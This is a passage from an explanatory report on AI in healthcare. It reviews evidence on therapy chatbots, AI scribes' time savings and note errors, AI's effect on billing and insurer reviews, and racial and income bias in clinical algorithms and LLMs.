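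OpenAI chose both the test cases and the standard, so its figures need outside confirmation. Two independent tests from 2026 had mixed results. In the Mount Sinai test, one visible safeguard in ChatGPT Health was still inconsistent months after the update. But in the psychiatric triage test of 15 chatbots, a later model, GPT-5.4, missed none of the 28 emergencies. Both tests used single messages, so they don't show whether safeguards now keep working after hours of conversation.

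### Laws on therapy chatbots

Several US states passed laws on these products in 2025. Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists may use AI for administrative work. Utah required mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human and restricted the sale of users' health information. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services.

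Illinois's ban on chatbots offering therapy applies most clearly to products sold as therapy, some of which have been tested in trials. A general chatbot that makes no such claim may escape the ban, even if many people use it for therapy. California's requirement depends less on how a company describes its product and addresses a more specific danger.

### Is a chatbot better than no help?

Many people who turn to a chatbot have no access to a therapist. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries. Only 23% of people with depression in rich countries get minimally adequate treatment, and only 8% do in poorer countries. Jacobson told Dartmouth that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. Some people also prefer a chatbot because they don't expect it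 to judge them.

For people who would otherwise get no treatment, the right comparison is with no treatment, and Therabot and Kai both did well against it. But a workbook is also cheap and available at any hour, and in the Limbic trial it relieved symptoms about as much as the app. Chatbots may also help less when patients are already in the health system. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested the chatbot Wysa with people waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service. Depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, though the trial randomised only 76 people and lost track of 30.

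The argument is reasonable for someone with mild anxiety or low mood, especially if the chatbot has been tested in a trial and a clinician reviews its alerts. It is much weaker for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. The Limbic trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, and the Kai trial excluded those with severe disorders, so they provide little evidence about the people at greatest risk. In a crisis, people in many countries can instead call a free line answered by trained people at any hour, such as 988 in the United States, and anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

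## Do AI scribes give clinicians time back?

AI scribes are meant to spare clinicians some typing. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, cite an average of 2.3 hours of documentation for every eight hours of patient care. Physicians do some of this work at home in the evening, and studies have linked long hours in the record system to burnout.

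### From the conversation to the signed note

Once the patient agrees, the clinician starts an app, usually on a phone, that records the consultation. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording. An LLM then picks out what seems medically relevant and arranges it into a standard clinical note, with headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician corrects and signs the draft, and is then usually responsible for its contents.

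Errors can enter at every step. The recording misses anything nobody says aloud, such as a swollen ankle that the doctor sees but doesn't mention. Speech recognition can turn "fifteen" into "fifty", especially in a noisy room. The LLM may leave out a symptom the patient mentioned in passing, or report a normal heart examination that never took place, because notes of that type usually include one. The clinician may then sign the note without noticing the mistake. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are by far the most common error and are harder to spot than invented details, because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

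### Two randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from November 2024 to January 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or no scribe. The changes below are relative to the group without a scribe.

| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
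| Share of visits in which physicians used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time spent writing notes | 1.7% less | 9.5% less |
| 95% confidence interval for writing time | 9.4% less to 5.9% more | 17.2% less to 1.8% less |
| Well-being at work (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 | +2.69 |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 | −0.23 |

Only Nabla clearly cut writing time, but this is weak evidence that it is the better product. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, compared the two scribes directly and found 7.8% less writing time with Nabla (confidence interval 0.1% to 15.5%).

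Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which limited the time the scribes could save. If all the time Nabla saved came from the visits in which physicians used it, it cut writing time in those visits by about a third. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a non-randomised study at Stanford, found a similar reduction of 28%, or 73 seconds per visit. In both cases, physicians may have chosen the visits where a scribe would help most.

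The second trial took place at the University of Wisconsin between August 2024 and March 2025. All 66 participating physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received a scribe made by the company Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to three groups that started at different times (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). Practitioners who were still waiting served as a comparison for those who had begun. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the researchers chose this approach, called a stepped-wedge design, because it suits a hospital that cannot give everyone a new tool at once.

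The Wisconsin practitioners used the scribe for most of their notes, and Consultant360 reports that they spent about 22 minutes less per day on documentation. This reduction remained when Afshar and Baumann removed a few extreme readings. Work outside scheduled hours also appeared to fall, but without the extreme readings the reduction was about 11 minutes a day and no longer statistically significant. The scribe company did not fund the trial.

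### Sixteen minutes per eight hours of appointments

Rotenstein and colleagues' study, published in JAMA in April 2026, is much larger but not randomised. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, which introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers counted the 1,809 clinicians who received access as adopters, whether or not they used the scribe. They compared the change in adopters' working time with the change among the other clinicians over the same months.

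Clinicians who adopted AI scribes spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a reduction of about 10%. Some accounts of the study report the saving as 16 minutes per visit, which is impossible. Adopters had been spending about 2.7 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, so saving 16 minutes on each of just ten visits would have eliminated nearly all of it.

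Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the time saved on notes, probably because some of that time went into other tasks in the system, such as answering patients' messages or checking the AI's drafts. The reduction was small compared with the 7.4 hours or so that adopters spent in the system for every eight scheduled hours with patients before they had a scribe, including work in the evenings and on days off. Work outside scheduled hours fell by only 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, and researchers have linked scribes to higher billing.

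Some clinicians saved more time than the average. Those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only about a third of adopters used it that often. Heavy use may cause the larger saving, or clinicians may use the scribe more when it suits their work. Clinicians at four of the five health systems had opted in, so the results may not apply to less keen colleagues.

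Studies without a comparison group can greatly overstate how much time scribes save. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which note-writing time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users, so scribes may have saved only 12 seconds per visit. Simulations also overstate the savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut documentation time by 69% in staged primary care visits, far more than any of the large studies found in real clinics.

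### Why burnout improves more than the clock suggests

Early surveys reported large falls in burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. MedPage Today's *Ambient Dictation Works and Reduces Burnout* (2025) describes surveys at two medical centres that found a drop of 21.2 percentage points. The first study had no control group, and its survey was not anonymous, so some clinicians may have wanted to please the managers who had bought the tool. The surveys at the two centres had low response rates.

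The randomised trials also found improvements, which makes the effect harder to dismiss. In Wisconsin, burnout scores fell by 0.44 points on a 1-to-5 scale. But a saving of 10 to 20 minutes a day seems too small to explain the improvement, as one of the leaders of the JAMA study also said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*.

The large drop in burnout among Wisconsin practitioners partly reflects how researchers count it. The share with high exhaustion fell from 56% at the start of the trial to 35% at the end. Their average burnout score at the start was 2.49, just above the cut-off of 2.33 for high exhaustion, so a modest improvement could move many of them below it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.7, lowering everyone's score by 0.44 points would reduce the share above the cut-off from about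 59% to 34%.

A scribe may also make the work less tiring, even if it saves little time. Lisa Rotenstein, who led the JAMA study, said in TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* that she loves being able to look at and listen to her patients without worrying about missing a detail. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians described less mental strain and more attention to the patient. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) pooled two studies in which clinicians rated their work as less effortful and less rushed with a scribe.

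However, clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and burnout scores come from questionnaires. Volunteers who expect to like the tool may report feeling better once they get it, and those who don't get it may report feeling worse out of disappointment, as can happen with waiting lists in therapy trials.

The UCLA results show that saving time is not the main cause of the improvement in well-being. DAX Copilot produced no clear time saving, yet its users' well-being improved about as much as that of Nabla users. The improvement could come from reduced mental effort or from users' expectations. In a later trial at Duke University, reported in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteers tried two products in random order. Burnout fell with both, while after-hours work hardly changed. This trial leaves the same two explanations open because it never had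 a randomly chosen group work without a scribe.

The benefit showed no clear sign of fading during the 24-week Wisconsin trial, which suggests it was not only the excitement of a new tool, though 24 weeks is short compared with a medical career. Resignations, sick leave and cuts in working hours would be better measures than questionnaires because they depend less on what clinicians hope to feel. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for reduced mental workload and low for burnout. Scribes probably make the working day more bearable, but the trials cannot show how much of the improvement comes from clinicians knowing they have help.

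### How many mistakes do the notes contain?

AI scribes wrote worse notes than clinicians in the largest direct comparison of the two, which researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration published in April 2026. They played recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters then scored the notes out of 50 without knowing who or what had written them, according to UW Medicine. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, and the gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. The AI did especially badly when there was background noise or the speaker wore a mask.

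This comparison was demanding for the scribes because the clinicians wrote their notes outside a working clinic, without the next patient waiting. A doctor's usual notes may well be worse. The published averages combine all 11 products because contracts prevented the researchers from reporting on individual companies, so the best scribes may be considerably better than average.

A score out of 50 does not measure how dangerous the mistakes are. A 2025 study of five scribes, led by Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University, found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The Wisconsin team got more favourable results when it used an LLM to grade 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but the grader may overlook the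 same things as the LLM that wrote the note.

The Veterans study and Anderson's both examined draft notes, but the note that matters for patients is the one the clinician has corrected. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined these edited notes. Careful checking would remove many errors but would also use up some of the time saved, which is only about a minute per visit.

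### Summaries of the whole record

Hospitals also use LLMs to summarise patients' existing records. Mistakes in these summaries are harder to catch than mistakes in a scribe's draft, because the clinician checking a draft was present at the conversation, while one who opens a summary usually does so to avoid reading the full record.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint from Mount Sinai in New York that evaluated a summary tool built into Epic's record system. Researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and used AI software to check each one. The software flagged 11.8% as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary.

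The software's verdicts matched physicians' on 97% of statements, but this check covered only five summaries. If the software is wrong about 3% of the time, the true rate of errors in the summaries could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. A wrong date also counts the same as an invented allergy, so the rate does not show how often a summary could lead to harm.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good summary may not need most of them, but the tool cannot include a crucial fact that appears only in a note it didn't process. When clinicians generated a second summary for the same patient, it had the same meaning as the first in only 38% of cases. Some differences may be harmless changes of emphasis, but two doctors treating the same patient could receive different facts.

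Clinicians seemed aware of the problem. Of those surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking.

### What patients notice

Patients rarely object to scribes. In the Wisconsin trial, 99.9% agreed to be recorded. The 20 patients researchers interviewed said clinicians were more attentive and explained things more clearly. But the researchers had invited 856 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually enthusiastic. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study from Hawaii, notes that little research has measured patients' satisfaction. According to ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), UCLA researchers have registered an analysis of patients' experience in their trial that would allow a comparison with patients whose doctors had no scribe.

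There is almost no evidence on how AI scribes affect patients' health. The main results of the UCLA and Wisconsin trials concern only the clinicians. A doctor who listens more closely might make a better diagnosis, but an allergy missing from the note could lead to an injury. The UCLA physicians reported one mild adverse event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe. That is reassuring about immediate and obvious harm, but an omission may cause harm months later, when another doctor relies on the note.

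## Does AI make care cheaper or dearer?

AI could lower health spending by doing work that staff now do, by detecting illness while it is still cheap to treat, and by helping doctors avoid needless tests. In the United States, the largest hopes are for savings on administration, which takes up roughly 15% to 25% of health spending, according to AJMC. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, estimates that about $350 billion a year of that spending is waste.

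The same abilities can also raise spending. A doctor who finishes notes sooner can see, and bill for, more patients. Software that finds more possible disease leads to more follow-up tests. Fuller notes written by software can justify a higher charge for the same visit.

A company's savings also don't necessarily reduce what people pay for care. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. An insurer that processes a claim with less labour lowers the country's spending on administration, but one that pays less of the claim shifts the cost to the hospital or the patient.

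### How a fuller note raises the bill

US doctors bill an ordinary office visit at one of five levels, and more complex visits pay more. Payment for a hospital stay depends on the patient's diagnoses, so recording a secondary diagnosis (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move the stay into a higher-paying category. Insurers call a general rise in recorded complexity an increase in "coding intensity".

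Suppose a Level 3 visit pays $100 and a Level 4 visit pays $140. A doctor treats a sore knee and adjusts the patient's blood pressure tablets but writes down only the knee, so the visit counts as Level 3. An AI scribe would also record the change of tablets, which might make the visit Level 4 and raise the bill by $40 for the same care.

After one group of hospitals introduced a scribe, it found that Level 5 visits among established patients rose by 5% and Level 4 visits by 7%, bringing in an extra $1,004 per clinician per month. At the invented prices above, a clinician would bring in that much by moving about 25 visits a month up one level. PHTI took these figures from a report on the scribe company Suki, which has an interest in showing that its product pays for itself.

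Other estimates are much lower. Advisory Board (2026) cites a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which physicians with a scribe brought in roughly $3,000 more a year, or $250 a month. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports a gain of $167 per clinician per month in the five-centre JAMA study that found modest time savings. That is about $79 for each extra visit, so the gain probably comes from additional patients rather than higher billing codes. Extra visits also raise spending, but the money pays for additional care.

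### The insurers' $942 million

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of US health insurers, published the most quoted estimate in September 2026. Its members pay hospitals' bills, so it has an interest in showing that the bills are too high. The association analysed inpatient claims and estimated that more complex coding cost its members an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, according to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026).

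The main example was patients having major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, recorded partial intestinal blockages among these patients rose by 55% and recorded acid overload rose by 33%. Diagnoses of anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells, also rose, but blood transfusions did not. Luke Chalker of BCBSA concluded that AI was "identifying more billable conditions, not sicker patients".

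The $942 million is the estimated cost of the whole rise in recorded complexity, and the analysis doesn't show how much of that rise AI caused. BCBSA points out that more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools as the codes rose, and that software can easily spot a diagnosis based on a single laboratory value. Chalker himself told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute", according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). Comparing hospitals that adopted the tools with similar hospitals that had not yet done so would be more convincing. The sum is also modest for insurers that cover more than 100 million people, at less than $10 per person over two years.

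An earlier BCBSA analysis, from March 2026, looked at anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. In the 10% of hospitals where recorded complexity had grown fastest, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from about 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% by early 2025, according to Becker's *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*. These hospitals were selected for their fast growth, which made a large rise more likely, so they are not typical. BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* put the added maternity spending at $22 million. The association then made a much more speculative projection that about $2.3 billion of hospital spending nationwide "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

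### Exaggeration, or work that used to go unbilled?

Hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association represents the hospitals that receive these payments. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, changes in coding rules and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals. It also reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But the index is calculated from the diagnoses that hospitals bill, so it would rise with fuller coding even if patients were no sicker. Ageing also cannot explain why a diagnosis tripled in less than three years among women giving birth.

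The AHA has stronger evidence when it accuses insurers of the same practice. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to the government's standard insurance for older people, and they receive more money for members with more recorded illness. The AHA cites a finding by Congress's Medicare advisers that exaggerated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

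LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling billing software blame the billing system and say their tools correct years of incomplete notes. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but they may well be partly right. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate and had not been recorded before, but that some "clinically just don't really matter" to the patient's care.

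Whaley's explanation fits the anaemia figures well. Doctors usually reserve transfusions for severe anaemia. If hospitals had always seen mild cases and only recently started to record them, diagnoses would rise without more transfusions. The codes would be accurate, yet insurers would pay more for the same care. Exaggeration could produce the same pattern, so claims data alone cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, independent doctors would have to check a random sample of bills against the patients' full records, including some from before the hospital had AI.

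Even accurate coding can raise costs, because insurers and hospitals agreed on current prices when notes were less complete. Insurers could respond by paying less for each code. That would roughly cancel the gain for hospitals with AI, but hospitals without it would lose money. PHTI notes that hospitals without such tools tend to be smaller, rural and independent.

### The Peterson report of October 2026

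PHTI's October report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, concludes that AI is likely to make US care more expensive unless the payment system changes. Most US providers are paid for each visit or procedure, a system called fee-for-service. According to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), the report finds that the AI tools that fit this system, mainly for billing and claims, have spread fastest. Clinical tools that might reduce the need for care have a weaker business case, because a clinic loses the fee for each visit it prevents.

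Paying a fee each time an AI treats someone could also raise total spending sharply, even if each consultation is cheap. A doctor can see only so many patients a day, which limits the bill, but software has no such limit. Some of the extra money might be well spent on people who now go without care.

PHTI considers other ways to pay but finds none that suits every use. A fixed sum per patient removes the reward for providing more services, but doesn't by itself cover the upfront cost of reorganising a clinic around AI. Payment for better outcomes could create a reason to invest.

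PHTI neither sells billing tools nor pays claims, so it is more neutral than the insurers or the hospitals, but its evidence on billing is still thin. Much of it comes from private workshops where, according to its director, Caroline Pearson, investors, insurers and providers all agreed that scribes were increasing coding intensity. The providers' agreement is significant because they had little reason to admit this, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. Pearson told Axios in April 2026 that good data for 2025 did not yet exist. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also calls the overall effect on spending uncertain, and the University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of it.

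Forecasters nevertheless expect higher costs. The consultancy PwC predicts that medical costs in employers' health plans will grow by 9% next year and lists AI-assisted documentation among the largest drivers, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that labour and supplies still account for more of the increase. Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term and save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). The evidence for the short-term increase is stronger than the evidence for later savings. AI is probably raising US medical bills already, but nobody has measured by how much, or how much of the increase is offset by savings elsewhere.

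### The price of an LLM's advice

AI could also change spending by changing what doctors order. In the 200 cases Xi summarised, the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the ones physicians chose. One likely reason is that an LLM can add a test to its list without effort, and no patient has to travel for it or wait for the result. Benchmarks may encourage LLMs to add more. NOHARM, for example, gives credit for every appropriate action an answer includes, and its expert raters did not have to stay within a budget.

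The ratio compares the cost of recommended care, not actual spending. Suppose a physician's plan costs $200 and the LLM's costs $640. A doctor who adds a quarter of the $440 difference spends $310, or 55% more, while one who treats the LLM's list as a reminder might add only one cheap blood test. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the extra tests were wasteful. A test that finds a cancer early may be worth its price.

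Actual spending can also fall. In the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o, spending on antibiotics fell by more than the LLM cost to run. But those clinics had far fewer expensive tests to offer than an American hospital.

### How an insurer's automated review works

Insurers use AI to assess requests for prior authorisation before treatment and to check bills afterwards. A request contains codes for the diagnosis and the proposed treatment, often with part of the patient's record. Software checks that the patient is insured and that the treatment needs approval, then compares the record with the insurer's criteria. If the request meets them all, the software may approve it within minutes. Otherwise it prompts for missing information or passes the case to a nurse or doctor, sometimes with a summary or a suggested decision. A reviewer with a long queue may be inclined to accept that suggestion, showing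 the same automation bias that affects clinicians.

PHTI cites estimates that prior authorisation cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, though some of the care it prevents may have been necessary. Each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. AI could reduce these costs, but it also makes it easier to send another request or ask another question. If the combined cost of a round fell from $70 to $35 but the average request took three rounds instead of one, the total would rise to $105. Participants in PHTI's workshop described such "bot wars", and PHTI found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

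Settling the matter during the patient's visit might work better. If a doctor requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy and the guideline supports 12, the software could approve 12 at once and explain what the doctor would need to provide to request more. The pharmacy company Optum Rx reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic. These are the company's own figures and cover a narrow range of uses.

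Wrongful denials of coverage are the main fear. Patients and doctors appeal only 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage, and 82% of those appeals succeed. We can't assume that unappealed denials are wrong as often, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case. But some must also have been wrong, and a model trained on past decisions would learn them as correct. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher, warns in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that AI could in this way "replicate a bad human system", though her team also found benefits.

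Insurers say people make the important decisions. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at Blue Cross Blue Shield companies. The AHA complains that software automatically "downcodes" visits, paying for them at a lower level without anyone reading the notes. Both accounts could be true if insurers don't count a reduced payment as a clinical denial.

### nH Predict and WISeR

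The best-known lawsuit over AI and denied care concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will need further care, for example in a nursing home. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They claimed an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Very few patients appeal, so this figure does not measure the error rate for all decisions.

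UnitedHealth says in its defence that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The company also told Stateline that a board of clinicians and scientists reviews its AI models for accuracy and fairness.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the tool had wrongly denied anyone care, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence. A US Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. That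 rise is consistent with the families' account but does not show that the tool caused it.

Medicare is now trying AI-assisted review itself. Its standard insurance has rarely required prior authorisation, but a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced it in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. The pilot covers a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies assess the requests, and Medicare says that only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

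The companies in WISeR earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to refuse too much care. Medicare says it also adjusts their pay for the quality of their work. A fair evaluation would count both the money saved and the patients who went without useful treatment, and would compare the six states with similar ones outside the pilot.

### Eye screening in public programmes

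In a public programme with a fixed budget, nobody earns more by billing a higher code, and AI has to save money by replacing work. Tufail and colleagues (2016) tested this in the National Health Service's screening for diabetic eye damage in England, comparing three programs with human graders on photographs from 20,258 patients. One program, iGradingM, classed every image as diseased or ungradable, so the researchers analysed only EyeArt and Retmarker further. EyeArt could replace the first human grader at a lower cost per correct result only if it was priced below £2.71 per patient, and Retmarker only if it was priced below £3.82. EyeArt detected 93.8% of the patients who needed referral, and Retmarker detected 85.0%.

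Those programs are now old. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) modelled the costs of a newer deep-learning system in Singapore's national programme. Screening cost $77 per patient a year with human graders, $66 with software alone, and $62 when people checked the images that the software had flagged. The human check saved more than it cost by removing false alarms that would otherwise have led to specialist appointments. These figures are modelled estimates, not recorded savings, and they depend on the price of the software, which a supplier could raise once a programme no longer employs enough graders to do without it.

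## Does AI treat groups of patients unequally?

A medical AI can be accurate on average and still fail one group of patients. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients in the majority and 75% of those in a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Its overall accuracy is 93%, which doesn't reveal the gap. Developers will find it only if they calculate results for each group separately, which requires recording each patient's group.

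### Where the differences come from

Sometimes the training data include too few patients from a group. A learning algorithm is trained to reduce its total errors, and a small group contributes little to that total. *Digital health promotion* gives the example of heart disease trials that enrolled more men than women. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists underdiagnosis by chest X-ray algorithms among known cases of bias. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models that predicted intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks did worse for poorer people. Having too few patients may not explain all of these cases, since people who see doctors less often also have less information in their records.

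More data will not make a model fair if developers train it to predict the wrong thing. They often use something easy to measure, such as spending, as a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as need. If the two are related differently in different groups, even a perfect prediction of the stand-in will be unfair.

A model can also learn from unequal care that is recorded as correct. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. It also cites an experiment in which half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model trained to imitate such doctors would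 learn to undertreat the same patients, and it would score well on any test that used the doctors' decisions as the right answers.

Lung disease may pose a similar problem. Doctors have often adjusted breathing tests for race, assuming that Black patients normally have smaller lungs. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, lung disease went undiagnosed disproportionately often in Black patients, and in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel decided that race should no longer be used to interpret the tests. A model trained on older diagnoses could still reflect the adjustment for race.

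### The risk score that predicted spending

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target is a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader for data science students, reprints the full paper.

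Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

Although the algorithm did not use race, it was biased because it used predicted medical spending over the following year as a measure of need. Sick people usually cost more, but spending understates Black patients' need. They cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they faced more barriers to care and had less reason to trust it. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

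The score did predict spending accurately. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A hospital that checked only whether predicted and actual spending matched in both groups would have found almost nothing wrong.

To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study's abstract describes these figures as the percentage of Black patients who receive extra help, but that percentage is different and much smaller.

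The researchers also trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share who were Black | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
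| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When the model predicted illness instead of spending, the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding patients with high costs, which might matter to an insurer.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one academic centre. But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and spending reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

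Human review corrected very little of the bias. Doctors could consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Developers can look for bias much earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three targets from the records of only 1,024 patients.

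### Changing only the patient's description

An LLM has no single target that developers can correct in this way. Researchers instead give it the same medical case several times, changing only the patient's stated race, income or other traits, and compare the advice.

The largest such test, published in April 2025, gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes. For some patients described as LGBTQIA+, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*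 (2025) also covers the findings. Mount Sinai calls the results a snapshot, and all nine models are now old.

LLMs also give different answers to the same prompt, and few audits allow for this. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical LLM was given each prompt twice and chose a different action in 8.7% of the pairs. If a model's advice changes in 9% of cases when the patient's race is changed, its usual inconsistency may account for all of the change.

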